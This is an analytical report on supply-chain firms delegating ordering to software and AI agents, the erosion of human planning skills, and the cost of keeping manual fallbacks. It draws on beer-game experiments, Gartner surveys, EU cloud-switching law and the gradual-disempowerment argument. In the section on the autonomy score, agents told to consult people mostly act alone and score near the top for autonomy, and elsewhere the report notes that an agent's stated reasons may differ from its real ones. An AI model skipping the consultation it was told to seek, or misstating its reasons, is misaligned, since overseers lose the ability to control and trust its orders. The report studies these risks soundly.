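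Even a modest cut in junior jobs can have a large effect later. For example, a planning department might have 60 experienced planners and 40 juniors. Five experienced planners leave each year, and the department replaces them by promoting one in eight juniors. It then cuts ten junior jobs, which is 10% of its staff and close to the average in the survey. At the same promotion rate, the remaining 30 juniors supply fewer than four experienced planners a year. The difference is barely noticeable for the first year or two, but after eight years the department is short of about ten experienced planners, a sixth of the original number.

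The department could promote its juniors sooner, but they would have less experience. It could also recruit from competitors, which works for one firm but not for a whole industry that has made the same cuts. Or it might need fewer experienced planners by then, because the software has improved. Employing fewer would be a reasonable saving in normal times, but it would leave fewer people to take over if the software failed.

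Tess Frenzel, an analyst at Gartner, warned that AI was reducing entry-level staff faster than most supply chain chiefs were redesigning how they develop talent. According to Gartner, the most successful quarter of the organisations it studied now expect more skill and experience from new recruits, and give them less repetitive work and more important decisions. Gartner defined success partly by how much AI and automation an organisation used, so the comparison doesn't show that this approach produces better planners. Recruits may well learn more from important decisions than from copying figures between spreadsheets, but those who have never worked out how much to order may struggle to notice when the software gets it wrong. An employer that demands experience from beginners also depends on other employers to provide it.

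Gartner's *Preparing Supply Chain Planners for the AI-Enabled Future* (2026) attributes 70% of learning to hands-on experience, 20% to colleagues and 10% to formal training. These figures match an old rule of thumb among training managers and don't measure how planners learn. But they fit what happened at AccComp, where Amy sat through training sessions and learned little until she had to do the work.

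Gartner also expects planners to stay central, because 84% of supply chain chiefs think AI agents will make decisions affecting less than 10% of the cost of goods sold. But planners could still get no practice with most of a firm's products, because those products can make up a small share of its costs. If the slowest-selling 60% of a retailer's products account for 8% of its costs, the retailer could hand all of them over to agents and stay below 10%.

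None of this shows that planners have already become less skilled, and there is very little direct evidence either way. The field studies of overrides compared planners with software that was still running. For the outages at Marks & Spencer, Co-op and United Natural Foods, nobody has published a comparison of employees who had once ordered by hand with those who had not. A firm could make this comparison fairly easily by hiding the software's recommendations from both groups, asking them to order the same products, and seeing whose orders came closest to what customers bought.

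### What a firm can relearn, rehire or rebuild

Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling can erode both "the expertise of individuals and the capacity of organizations". A firm can lose a procedure while it still has skilled people, or have nobody with the judgement to apply the procedures it has kept. These losses happen at different speeds and have to be repaired in different ways.

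| What the firm loses | How quickly | How it can repair the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' memory of the work | Probably over months or years without practice; nobody has measured this for planners | Practice and courses, which took about two years at AccComp |
| Experienced successors | Over several years, as older staff leave and too few juniors replace them | Hiring and training beginners, or recruiting from other firms |
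| Procedures | Gradually as people stop asking how the software works, or in a day if a specialist leaves or the firm deletes an old program | Help from the vendor or former staff, and study of old records |

Procedures are often the easiest of these to recover, as long as the program or someone who understands it is still available, as Tesco's developers were. If neither is available, the firm can write new rules using the simple reorder formulas in textbooks. But it will have lost the special cases the old program handled, and may rediscover them only by placing bad orders.

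People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a firm whose planners are merely out of practice has a head start. A shortage of experienced planners takes much longer to fix. If a planner has to work through four Christmases to learn to judge promotions well, a recruit needs four years, however much the firm spends on courses.

Each repair also depends on the people and tools the firm still has. Beginners learn faster beside experienced colleagues, and a written procedure is easier to follow if someone can explain it. AccComp still had a department head who knew the rules, an old program that worked, and a vendor willing to sell its help. A grocer whose planners all arrived after the software would have to look outside the firm for someone who had ordered food by hand. Store teams at Morrisons ordered by hand until 2016, and an employee who was 45 then will turn 65 in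 2036.

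## AI agents that place the orders: simulated supply chains and actual use in 2026

A firm that runs short of experienced planners may try to replace them with AI agents. An AI agent is a language-model system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as placing orders, without a person approving each one. Tesco's ordering software applied rules that its developers had written, whereas an agent reads a plain-language description of the situation and replies with a decision. A firm can therefore use an agent without programming any ordering rules, which makes delegation quick but not necessarily easy to reverse. Much of the evidence on how well agents order comes from a classroom game.

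### Language models play the beer game

Business schools have long used the beer game, which dates from the 1960s, to teach how supply chains go wrong. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each player's only decision is how many cases of beer to order from the next one each week. They can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs 1.00. Together, the players try to keep the total cost low. Customers buy four cases a week for four weeks, then eight a week until the end.

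In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. Each week every agent received its stock, its unfilled orders, the latest order from its customer and a few other figures, and replied with an order quantity. The researchers compared the results with those of 12 student teams at Georgia Tech, which had more than 100 students in total. They cite earlier research in which experienced managers played the game about as well as students.

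The student teams' average cost over 20 weeks was 3,207. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142, and Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 728, though one of the paper's tables lists a different Qwen model beside the 728 figure. When Qwen's agents also saw current customer demand and had a spending limit, their average cost fell to 652, about 80% below the students'.

That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because a few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. The median team spent 1,735, less than GPT-5 mini did. The result for Qwen is more convincing, since only one team spent less than Qwen's average of 728. However, the researchers excluded a team with a cost of 208,920, a figure that may have been a typing mistake. Including it would have raised the students' average to more than 20,000.

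Older models did much worse. GPT-4o mini had an average cost of 7,093, and Meta's Llama 3.3 had an average of 11,743. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Models more capable than any of these were available by late 2026 and would probably have lower average costs.

But a low average can hide expensive failures. The researchers ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, changing nothing between runs.

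| Who placed the orders | Average cost | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 6,239 | 14,755 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |

The students' average covers six teams. The paper gives it as 6,739, but the results it lists average 6,239. The researchers again left out one team, which had spent nearly 80,000. People were therefore at least as erratic as the agents, although the students' results varied partly because the teams themselves differed. Among the agents, the same model in the same situation sometimes spent twice its own average.

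### How one bad order grows

Suppose every firm in the chain has been selling four cases a week. Each wants three weeks' expected sales in stock or on order, which is 12 cases, and moves its forecast halfway towards the latest order it receives. One week the retailer's agent orders 12 cases instead of four, although customers are still buying four.

The wholesaler now expects to sell eight cases a week, halfway between four and 12, so its target rises from 12 cases to 24. It orders 12 cases to replace those it is sending the retailer and another 12 to reach the new target. The distributor and the factory react in the same way.

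| Firm | Order received | New forecast | New target | Order placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12, by mistake |
| Wholesaler | 12 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Distributor | 24 | 14 | 42 | 54 |
| Factory | 54 | 29 | 87 | 129 |

The mistake was eight cases, but the factory brews 125 more than it needs to. At each step the excess grows by the same factor:

1 + weeks of stock wanted × weight on the latest order = 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5

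The next week the retailer has beer to spare, and none of the four firms orders anything. Customers will take about 31 weeks to drink the surplus. Storing it costs about 62 a week at first, compared with an average of about 36 a week for Qwen's four agents together in the 20-week game.

Supply chain researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect, and it happens with human planners and conventional software too. A real change in demand usually starts it, but Long and colleagues found that agents could also start it themselves. Even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, the agents' orders differed from run to run. The differences were small at the retailer and grew further up the chain and as the weeks passed. The agents' orders did not become more stable with experience, although the agents had access to the costs of their earlier orders.

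The researchers attribute the bad orders to the agents overreacting to unfilled orders and ignoring beer that was already on its way, as people also do. An agent that is ten cases short might order ten a week for three weeks because the first delivery hasn't arrived, and end up receiving 30.

### What made the agents steadier

The researchers tried asking a model the same question many times and using its most common answer, which should remove most of the bad orders if they are random errors. They did this with ten answers and then with 100, and the orders varied about as much as before. Repeating the question doesn't help when the model consistently fails to count the beer in transit.

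Limiting what each agent could spend worked better. With a limit based on twice the total customer demand, Qwen's average cost in the 25-week game fell by 22% and the cost of its worst run fell by 45%. The limit stops extreme orders but doesn't make the agent better at choosing sensible ones.

Its weakness is that somebody has to know roughly what demand will be. In the earlier bean warehouse example, daily sales jumped from 100 cases to 250. A daily limit of twice normal sales would have stopped an agent from ordering enough unless an employee noticed and raised the limit.

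Giving the agents more information had mixed effects. Telling them the current week's customer demand lowered costs by 7% to 38% for every model the researchers tested this way. Five weeks of demand history, with an analysis of how much demand varied, helped the older GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the newer models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone. Rewording the instructions also had unpredictable effects. A more specific description of the goal cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised GPT-5 mini's by 22% and Qwen's by 70%. A firm that improves its instructions for one model may therefore get worse ordering when it switches to another.

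Training had the largest effect. The researchers had Qwen play groups of games with invented demand, compared the costs within each group, and adjusted the model to make the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. All four agents used the same model, which learned from every stage of the chain. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353, even though it had no spending limit and was tested on a demand pattern it had not trained on.

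When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's own costs, the agents did worse than with no training. Outside the game, a shop, a wholesaler and a brewery usually belong to different owners. A retailer could train agents together for its own shops and depots, but to include its suppliers it would need their cost data.

The game is also much simpler than real ordering, with one product, accurate stock figures and no supplier that closes without warning. The published results don't compare the agents with an ordinary ordering formula, though in most large firms an agent would replace a program rather than a team of students. The study is good evidence that language models can handle a simple ordering job and that their mistakes spread, but much weaker evidence that a grocer would gain by letting them order its fresh food.

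### What firms were actually doing

If Gartner's figures are right, firms have spent heavily on automating supply chain planning but let the software make few decisions on its own. In November and December 2025, the advisory firm surveyed 243 senior leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 83% of the organisations had spent at least $3 million on this automation. Gartner forecasts that by 2030 only 5% of organisations automating their planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. It attributes this to poor data, unprepared staff and the continuing need for human oversight.

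Other reports also describe firms buying more AI than they use. Gartner (2026) estimated in April that 5% of firms with supply chain software had adopted the software's agent features in 2025, and predicted that 60% would do so by 2030. *Chief supply chain officers unclear on AI investment returns* (Davison, 2026) describes a survey in which AI accounted for 67% of digital investment in supply chains, but 55% of supply chain chiefs were unclear about the returns. Gartner (2026) said in May that even among leading organisations whose AI investments had paid off, few had truly embedded AI in their core operations.

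Agents have gone furthest in some kinds of purchasing. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with many of its smaller suppliers, according to Trumpler and colleagues. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already close deals at scale while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Small contracts are a sensible place to start because overpaying for shop fittings does less harm than running out of milk.

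The 5% forecast looks strange given that Morrisons' system was making 13 million ordering decisions a day in 2017. If those count as autonomous planning decisions, Morrisons passed the 10% mark long ago, and so did Amazon. Gartner must be using a narrower definition, probably one that separates a program following set rules from a system that works out for itself what to do. McDaniel (2026), writing for Gartner, notes that supply chain executives agreed AI had been part of their processes for at least a decade. The forecast therefore covers how much of the remaining planning people will hand over, and is little guide to how much ordering they have already given up.

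Gartner has also predicted that 60% of planners' roles will shift from carrying out operations to strategic oversight by 2029, according to Food Logistics' *Human Plus AI*. Both forecasts can come true only if people keep approving what the software proposes. Suppose the software drafts all 1,000 of a planner's weekly decisions, and she approves 950 in batches and works on the other 50. Her job is now mostly oversight, but the software has decided nothing alone. However, Food Logistics says autonomous systems will manage the routine decisions, which suggests that nobody will approve them one by one. If that happened at most firms, far more than 5% would pass the 10% mark.

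An older forecast is harder to reconcile. SupplyChain360's *CSCO Role Evolves as AI Automates Supply Chain Decision-Making* reports that Gartner expected agents to make 15% of day-to-day supply chain decisions by 2028. Even if 5% of firms handed over every decision and the other 95% stayed just below 10%, the average would be only about 14.5%, two years later. The older forecast covers warehouses and customer service as well as planning, and a few very large firms could raise the total, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. Still, Gartner has either become more cautious or is counting different things. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) was bolder again, predicting that 60% of supply chain disruptions will be resolved without human intervention by 2031.

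The planner who approves 950 drafts is a worrying case for reversibility. She would get about as little practice as AccComp's accountants did, yet her firm could truthfully say in a survey that people make all its planning decisions.

### Granting authority one decision at a time

The stages of delegation described earlier can apply to single decisions as well as to whole departments. Gibson reports that Gartner advises classifying each planning decision by its value, complexity and risk before choosing whether AI should support, augment or automate it. Gartner (2025) recommended fully automating only tasks to which people add little.

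Trumpler and colleagues' framework provides a way to check what happens afterwards. It treats each task as a separate unit and distinguishes three arrangements. In delegation, the agent receives a task and completes it alone. In consultation, it does the work but has to ask for approval or information before it continues. In collaboration, people and agents share the task throughout. The bean warehouse might divide its decisions like this:

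| Decision | The agent's part | The employee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat order close to the reorder formula's figure | Places the order | Checks a sample each week |
| Repeat order far above that figure | Prepares the order and asks | Approves or refuses it |
| First order for a new product | Finds sales of similar products | Talks to the supplier and sets the quantity with the agent |
| Change of supplier | Compares the offers | Decides |

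The field studies of overrides support giving people the third decision, because merchants did best with new products. The second row works like the spending limit in the beer game, except that an employee can approve a large order when demand really has jumped.

The framework then calculates an autonomy score from the agent's records:

score = w × (share of tasks the agent created itself) + (1 − w) × (1 − share of tasks on which it consulted someone)

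The firm chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks in a week, creates 600 of them itself and consults someone about 50. With equal weights (w = 0.5), its score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.78. The agent appears to be working almost alone, though the 50 consultations may have covered every unusually large order. The score is therefore more useful when a firm calculates it separately for each kind of decision. If the share of large orders with a consultation falls from 100% to 70%, the agent has started placing some of them without permission.

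However, the score counts a request for approval the same way whether the employee studies it for ten minutes or clicks "yes" at once. A firm would also need to record how often its employees refuse requests, and occasionally include a bad order to see whether anyone notices.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of a ten-week beer game. They changed the instructions for one firm's agent at a time, ranging from leaving every decision to the user to working without help. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor (average €211) and about €7 higher for the retailer (average €157). The score had no clear effect on costs at the factory or the wholesaler. The researchers suggest that agents near the customer may need closer supervision, but their experiment could not test supervision because the simulated user approved every request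 automatically. The agents also played badly. Their goals included meeting at least 95% of demand, but the retailer's agents met 29%. Shortages were unavoidable, though, because deliveries took at least four of the ten weeks.

The written instructions covered the whole range from obedience to independence, but the scores averaged 0.83 and clustered near the top. Telling an agent to consult people therefore seems to control it only loosely. A firm that wants a person to approve large orders should set up its ordering system to reject any that lack that approval.

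### Whether agents make delegation easier to undo

An agent can describe its reasons in plain language, which older planning software rarely does. Trumpler and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations help people inspect and revise an agent's decisions. Explanations could plausibly help firms take back decisions too, but AccComp's accountants rarely read the ones their program offered. A language model's explanation may also differ from the real reason for its order.

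Agents might also stand in for missing staff when the main planning system fails. The beer game offers some support for this, since a small model with no training in ordering did better than almost every student team. A firm could keep such a model on a computer outside its main network, like the separate emergency system Rob Elsey wanted for Co-op. Everything beyond the game result is conjecture. The agents in the game had exact stock figures, whereas Marks & Spencer's employees didn't know what was in the shops. If a firm has good stock figures, a spreadsheet with the reorder formula might do the job more predictably. An agent would be more useful for the messier tasks the formula doesn't cover, such as reading hundreds of suppliers' emails.

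Preparing for agents could preserve knowledge that firms now lose. Gartner (2026) advises firms to map their critical decisions and record what employees know from experience, so that both people and machines can use it. Gartner offers no evidence that these records work as a fallback. But if AccComp had written down every step of its depreciation work, its accountants would have known about the entry they were missing. Employees would also need to be able to read the record during an outage.

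Agents may make reversal harder because they can act on more of a company's operations than an ordering program, which usually does one job. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, describe agents that detect a disruption, weigh the options and act across a company's operations in minutes, where people working between disconnected systems once took days. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software, and they give no data to support the claim about speed. If the claim is right, mistakes will also spread faster. If an agent wrongly flagged a bean supplier as having failed, within ten minutes it might cancel that supplier's order, buy 2,000 cases elsewhere, book lorries and move stock between depots. An employee could switch the agent off in a second, but would then have to call two suppliers and a haulier to undo its actions,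 and the first supplier might already have sold the beans to someone else.

That example is invented, but the beer game supports part of it. The effects of early orders stayed in the chain and grew, as surplus stock and unfilled orders. Stopping the retailer's agent in the second week would not have removed the 125 cases that had already been brewed.

Giving an agent wide access may also weaken the separation between systems, which limited the damage in the outages at Co-op and Morrisons. An agent that can act in the ordering, warehouse and transport systems needs a connection to all three, so an attacker who took control of it might reach all three. This is an inference from how those outages spread, and neither involved an agent.

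Employees may also find an agent's work harder to copy. Potter and Disney could reconstruct Tesco's ordering rules from interviews because the rules were fixed. An untrained agent has no fixed rule, since it can order 20 cases in one run and 60 in another from the same starting point. The trained version of Qwen was much more consistent, so an employee could probably learn its ordering pattern by watching it, but another change of model or wording might alter that pattern.

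Long and colleagues ran the same game with models from several companies, which suggests that a firm could at least switch to another company's model without rebuilding its ordering process. Under the standard instructions, the worst model's costs were about sixteen times the best model's, so the firm would have to test the replacement first. It would also still depend on an agent, with no more employees able to place orders than before. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the staff they replaced with AI, often at higher cost, unless they overhaul their workforce planning. That prediction covers staff in general, not supply chain staff in particular. A firm that rehires will need to find people who still want the job and know how to do it.

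## What it costs to keep a way back, and who would pay

A firm can prepare to take decisions back while its software still works. Nobody seems to have published what these preparations cost a retailer. Databarracks sells continuity services, and its report on the attack on Marks & Spencer, *Anatomy of a Crisis*, recommends several preparations but gives no prices. The estimates below are for an invented grocer about the size of Marks & Spencer's food business. It makes a yearly profit of £450 million on sales of £9 billion, and has 13 depots, 1,050 shops and 7,000 products. The average shop stocks a quarter of the products. Each employee costs the grocer £50,000 a year.

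### Keeping people in practice

In a timed drill, employees handle ordering or run a depot without the software for a day, while managers record how long the first usable orders take and how many cases ship. Databarracks advises exercises at least every six months because people's ability to respond fades quickly without practice, though it cites no evidence for that interval.

Manual allocation cost Marks & Spencer about £7 million a week, or £1 million a day. At that rate, two drill days a year would cost the grocer £2 million, mostly in wasted food. The actual cost would probably be lower, because employees in a drill can check the real stock figures before a mistake reaches the shops. Planners could instead write out orders that nobody sends. This would take only their time, but it wouldn't show whether a depot can work from a paper list.

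Two days a year can keep a procedure up to date, but they are too few to teach anyone judgement. To teach that, the grocer could leave 2% of its range, or 140 products, to people all year round. At ten seconds for each product in each shop, this takes about 13 people a day, or 20 employees allowing for weekends and holidays, at a cost of £1 million. These people may also place worse orders than the software. If their orders lowered the profit on those products by 6%, as the vetoes in the first car-parts experiment did, the grocer would lose another £500,000 or so. People do best with new products, but the 140 should include plenty of milk and bread, because most of the work in an outage is routine.

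Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose building this kind of practice into the software that hands out the work. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Google DeepMind, February 2026), is about AI agents that divide a job into tasks and pass each one to another agent or to a person. To counter the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, the researchers suggest that the system occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have given to a machine, and accept a small loss of efficiency. Experts who judge an agent's work could also be required to write down their reasons, or describe in advance how the decision might fail, so that they keep thinking about it.

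For junior staff, the researchers propose a system that tracks what each person can do and picks tasks slightly beyond that. An agent helps at first, then gradually does less. At the bean warehouse, a recruit might begin by checking an order the agent has drafted, later receive only the forecast, and eventually work out the order from raw sales data. This would replace some of the beginners' work that automation removes and teach more than watching an agent do the job.

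The proposal is tentative, and the researchers report no test of it. It could be expensive if a firm applied it to every kind of decision. At Morrisons, 1% of the daily ordering decisions would be 130,000, enough to occupy 45 people full time, so a firm would have to choose the few decisions staff would learn the most from. Even well-chosen single tasks would not give staff practice in getting a whole depot's orders out before the lorries leave, so the grocer would still need drills.

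The grocer could give more people practice by rotating 100 employees through its 20 manual planning jobs, with each person doing the work for about ten weeks a year. If everyone needs two days to settle in, the lost time would cost about £45,000 a year. During an outage, the grocer would have 100 people with recent experience instead of 20. Allocating the whole range manually would take more than 600 people a day, so those 100 would have to direct the others. Rotation would also leave buyers less time with their suppliers.

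### Saved data and a simple rule

The grocer's shops stock about 1.8 million combinations of product and shop. Their average sales and lead times would fit on a memory stick, but printed at 50 lines a page they would fill about 37,000 sheets of paper. A fallback on paper therefore needs either a much shorter list, such as a standard delivery for each of 20 types of shop, or a laptop and printer that never connect to the main network. The grocer might spend £100,000 a year on updating the copy and checking that employees can open it, and employees would still have to count the stock.

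They also need a rule for turning the data into orders. A crude rule would send each shop what it sold on the same day last week, minus any stock the shop reports having left. An employee would have to correct it for bank holidays and for products that sold out. Maintaining the rule and testing it every season might take three people, at £150,000 a year. The test can use last year's records to estimate how much food the rule would have wasted and how often shelves would have been empty, so the grocer would know roughly what its fallback would cost before having to use it.

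### The right to leave a supplier

A software supplier can make itself hard to leave by charging for the return of data or insisting on long notice. The EU's Data Act limits this for cloud services, including planning programs that a supplier runs on its own computers, as Blue Yonder does for some clients. It covers customers in the EU, so Morrisons and Marks & Spencer cannot rely on it for their British operations. The law's text on EUR-Lex sets these duties:

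| The provider's duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Let a customer start switching with no more than two months' notice | Since 12 September 2025 |
| Complete the move within 30 days after the notice period, or within up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible | Since 12 September 2025 |
| Keep the service running during the move, and keep the data available for at least 30 days afterwards | Since 12 September 2025 |
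| Charge no more for the switch than its own direct costs | Until 12 January 2027 |
| Charge nothing for the switch | From 12 January 2027 |

A firm can usually leave its provider in about three months, or about nine if the move is difficult, and it may extend the move once. Moving the data to the firm's own computers also counts as switching. According to DLA Piper (2025), these rights cover contracts signed before September 2025, but a provider can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early if it disclosed the penalty beforehand. Jurainfo reports that a European Commission expert group does not regard the two months' notice as a general right to cancel.

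The customer takes its data but not necessarily the method that turned the data into orders. The provider may withhold information about how its service works if releasing it could expose trade secrets, and does not have to rebuild the service on the new provider's computers (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A grocer could leave with every sales figure and still be missing a hidden step, as AccComp's accountants were.

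Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, lists the costs that will remain after the fees end. A customer may need engineers to test and reconnect its programs, may have to pay both providers during the move, and may have to rebuild features that the new service lacks. If a customer runs a second cloud alongside the first, providers can also still charge their actual costs for transferring data to it. This affects a firm that wants a permanent backup elsewhere, because it would be copying data out constantly. Nordqvist suggests a trial export before committing to a date. If the grocer did one every year, it might spend £100,000.

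Some suppliers may escape part of these duties. Programs built mostly for a single customer are already exempt from the ban on charges. The Commission has proposed exempting custom-made services from most of the switching rules if the contract predates 12 September 2025, along with smaller providers, though Taylor Wessing notes that they would still have to phase out charges. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a similar exemption for standard services that a provider has largely adapted to a customer. This could matter to large firms, which often have their planning software adapted. These proposals are not yet law. National governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027.

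These rights help when a firm chooses to take decisions back and has months to do it, but they are of little use on the first morning of an outage, when a supplier whose computers are down can't export anything.

### When a fallback pays for itself

A firm that wants only to maximise its average profit should keep a fallback if

p × (loss without the fallback − loss with it) > yearly cost of the fallback

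where p is the chance of a serious outage in any one year. If p is 5%, and an outage would cost £300 million without a fallback and £150 million with one, the fallback is worth 0.05 × £150 million, or £7.5 million a year. The £300 million is close to Marks & Spencer's first estimate of its own loss, but the other two numbers are invented.

| Measure | What it preserves | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
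| Two drill days | Working procedures, and knowledge of how long they take | £2 million |
| Manual planning of 2% of products | Judgement | £1.5 million |
| Staff rotation | A larger group of people with recent practice | £45,000 |
| Offline data | Average sales and lead times | £100,000 |
| Simple ordering rule | A method that employees understand | £150,000 |
| Trial export | The ability to leave the supplier | £100,000 |

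The measures cost about £3.9 million in total, so the grocer should pay for all of them if they would halve the loss and the alternative is to do nothing. But each measure should also justify its own cost. Saved data and a simple rule together cost £250,000. If they reduced the loss from £300 million to £220 million, they would be worth £4 million a year. If drills then reduced it to £190 million, they would be worth another £1.5 million a year, which is less than the £2 million the drills cost. In that case, the grocer should look for a cheaper drill, perhaps by testing three depots instead of 13.

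The calculation so far assumes the fallback works, but a fallback that employees haven't practised may fail. If it works with probability q, and the firm otherwise suffers the full loss, the fallback is worth p × q × £150 million a year.

| Yearly chance of a serious outage | Fallback always works | Fallback works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £1.5 million | £0.6 million |
| 5% | £7.5 million | £3 million |
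| 10% | £15 million | £6 million |

At a 5% chance of an outage, a fallback that costs £3.9 million a year must work 52% of the time to break even, so one that works 40% of the time is a bad investment. An unpractised fallback could also make an outage worse, because the firm may lose several days trying to use it. If a failed attempt raised the loss to £330 million, the fallback that works 40% of the time would be worth only £2.1 million a year. Even if failed attempts did no extra harm, regular drills that raised the chance of success from 40% to 90% would add £3.75 million a year, more than the drills cost. Drills may therefore be worth paying for mainly because they make the other preparations more reliable.

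Nobody knows these probabilities well. Large retailers have had too few long outages for anyone to tell whether the yearly chance is 1% or 10%, and the table's values change tenfold between the two. A manager who wants to avoid the expense can easily choose a low number.

The rule also treats a 5% chance of losing £300 million as no worse than losing £15 million every year. A firm with plenty of cash can accept that. A firm short of money might go bankrupt after the larger loss, as Archie Norman thought Marks & Spencer would have a few years earlier. Such a firm should be willing to pay more than the rule suggests.

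Insurance can weaken the incentive to prepare. If an insurer pays a third of any loss, the grocer's own loss is £200 million without a fallback and £100 million with one. The fallback is then worth £5 million a year to the grocer instead of £7.5 million, and the insurer gets the other £2.5 million. The insurer could return some of this through lower premiums for firms that pass a drill, but only if it can check that they ran the drill and didn't just fill in a form.

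### Why firms might still spend too little

A firm that keeps a fallback has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and the rival can use the difference to lower its prices. The strength of this pressure depends on what the firm is trying to keep. The £3.9 million set of measures would cost the invented grocer 0.04% of its sales, or less than half a penny on a £10 basket, and few shoppers would change grocer over that.

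Allocating the whole range by hand would take about 1,000 employees. Keeping them in reserve would cost £50 million a year, more than a tenth of the grocer's profit. At a 5% chance of an outage, even a fallback that prevented the entire £300 million loss would be worth only £15 million, so the grocer shouldn't keep this reserve whether or not its rivals keep one.

Managers' short time in the job may be a bigger problem than prices. A manager who cancels the drills shows a saving in the accounts every year. If the chance of an outage is 5% a year, a manager who stays for five years has a 77% chance of leaving before one happens, so the damage will probably occur under a successor.

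An outage also harms people who have no say in the firm's budget. Suppose an outage would cost customers, suppliers and other firms £100 million if the grocer had no fallback, and £20 million if it had one. The fallback is then worth another £4 million a year to them, which brings its total value to £11.5 million a year. If the fallback cost £10 million a year, the grocer would refuse to pay for it, even though its total value would exceed its cost.

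The firm's loss can also be larger than the public's. Databarracks reports that Next, Tesco and Sainsbury's all gained market share while Marks & Spencer was in trouble. When customers switch shops, the first shop's owners lose profit, but the customers can still buy food. The case for making firms spend more is therefore stronger where customers have no alternative, as in the villages served by Co-op's lifeline shops, or where an attack on a shared supplier disables several grocers at once.

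Large customers could insist on drills in their contracts with wholesalers and software suppliers. Small shops like those that UNFI serves have less bargaining power, so a government might have to set a minimum. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI agents competing on price and speed have a reason to skip expensive safety checks, so they want checks to be mandatory for some tasks, such as financial transactions. A similar rule could require every large grocer to supply its shops without its main software for one day a year. Because all of them would bear the cost, none could undercut the others by avoiding it. Shoppers would probably pay most of it through slightly higher prices. Regulators would have to watch the depots, because a firm could meet a weaker rule with a written plan that nobody practises.

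### From one firm to a whole economy

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition of this kind could eventually take away people's influence over society as a whole. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to consider what people want, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

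Competition drives the first step. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions in areas such as supply chains, so firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect software to take it over. The skill then becomes scarce, which gives firms another reason to use software. The cuts to entry-level jobs in Gartner's survey fit this pattern, though firms also cut such jobs for other reasons.

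Kulveit and colleagues think the problem would spread to governments, so people may not be able to rely on them to step in. Firms that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If governments respond by taxing AI and supporting the people it replaces, those people would depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

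The supply chain cases give some support to the early steps. Firms that took work back often relied on other organisations that still had the skill. Marks & Spencer had Greencore, AccComp had its old software vendor, and UNFI's customers had other wholesalers. A single firm can let its planners go and count on such help, but if every firm does so, the help may no longer exist. Taking work back could therefore become harder across an industry than its firms would expect from their own experience.

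The later steps require much more than losing ordering skills. In 2020 Amazon could not have gone back to buying by hand, yet its managers changed what its warehouses accepted within a day. People who can't do a job themselves may still be able to decide its purpose. They lose control in Kulveit and colleagues' sense only if they can no longer set goals, judge the results or change supplier, and none of the retailers studied here had reached that point.

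*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment and one other scenario, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption also matters for planning, because a stall would give firms time to learn which human skills they still needed. If progress continues, fewer and fewer people will have done the work themselves, and fewer firms will see a reason to train more people.

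### What firms may not need to keep

Some manual skills may be obsolete, and a firm loses little by giving those up. Nobody ever ordered Amazon's present range by hand, and a grocer has no reason to stay able to fill in 1.8 million order lines a day manually. But the grocer still needs people who can count stock, decide which shops come first and tell whether an order is absurd, because if its ordering system fails, it may have no replacement by morning.

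A second program may also be a better backup than people, because it can cover the whole range and needs no rest or practice. Suppose one costs £3 million a year and works nine times out of ten when the main program fails. With a 5% chance of an outage, it is worth £6.75 million a year. If both programs run on the same cloud or rely on the same stock records, the second might work only three times out of ten. It would then be worth £2.25 million a year, less than it costs. A firm therefore has to pay to keep the two programs separate as well as for the second program itself, which is why banks' duplicate systems are so expensive.

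Programs running on separate computers can still make the same decisions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying AI models creates a single point of failure. Gieger and Metzger add that firms with similar data and similar software could all rush to the same suppliers. A backup that uses a simple ordering rule would be less prone to these problems than a second copy of the same AI model. People would still have to choose between the two programs when their results differed, because the more sophisticated one is not always right.

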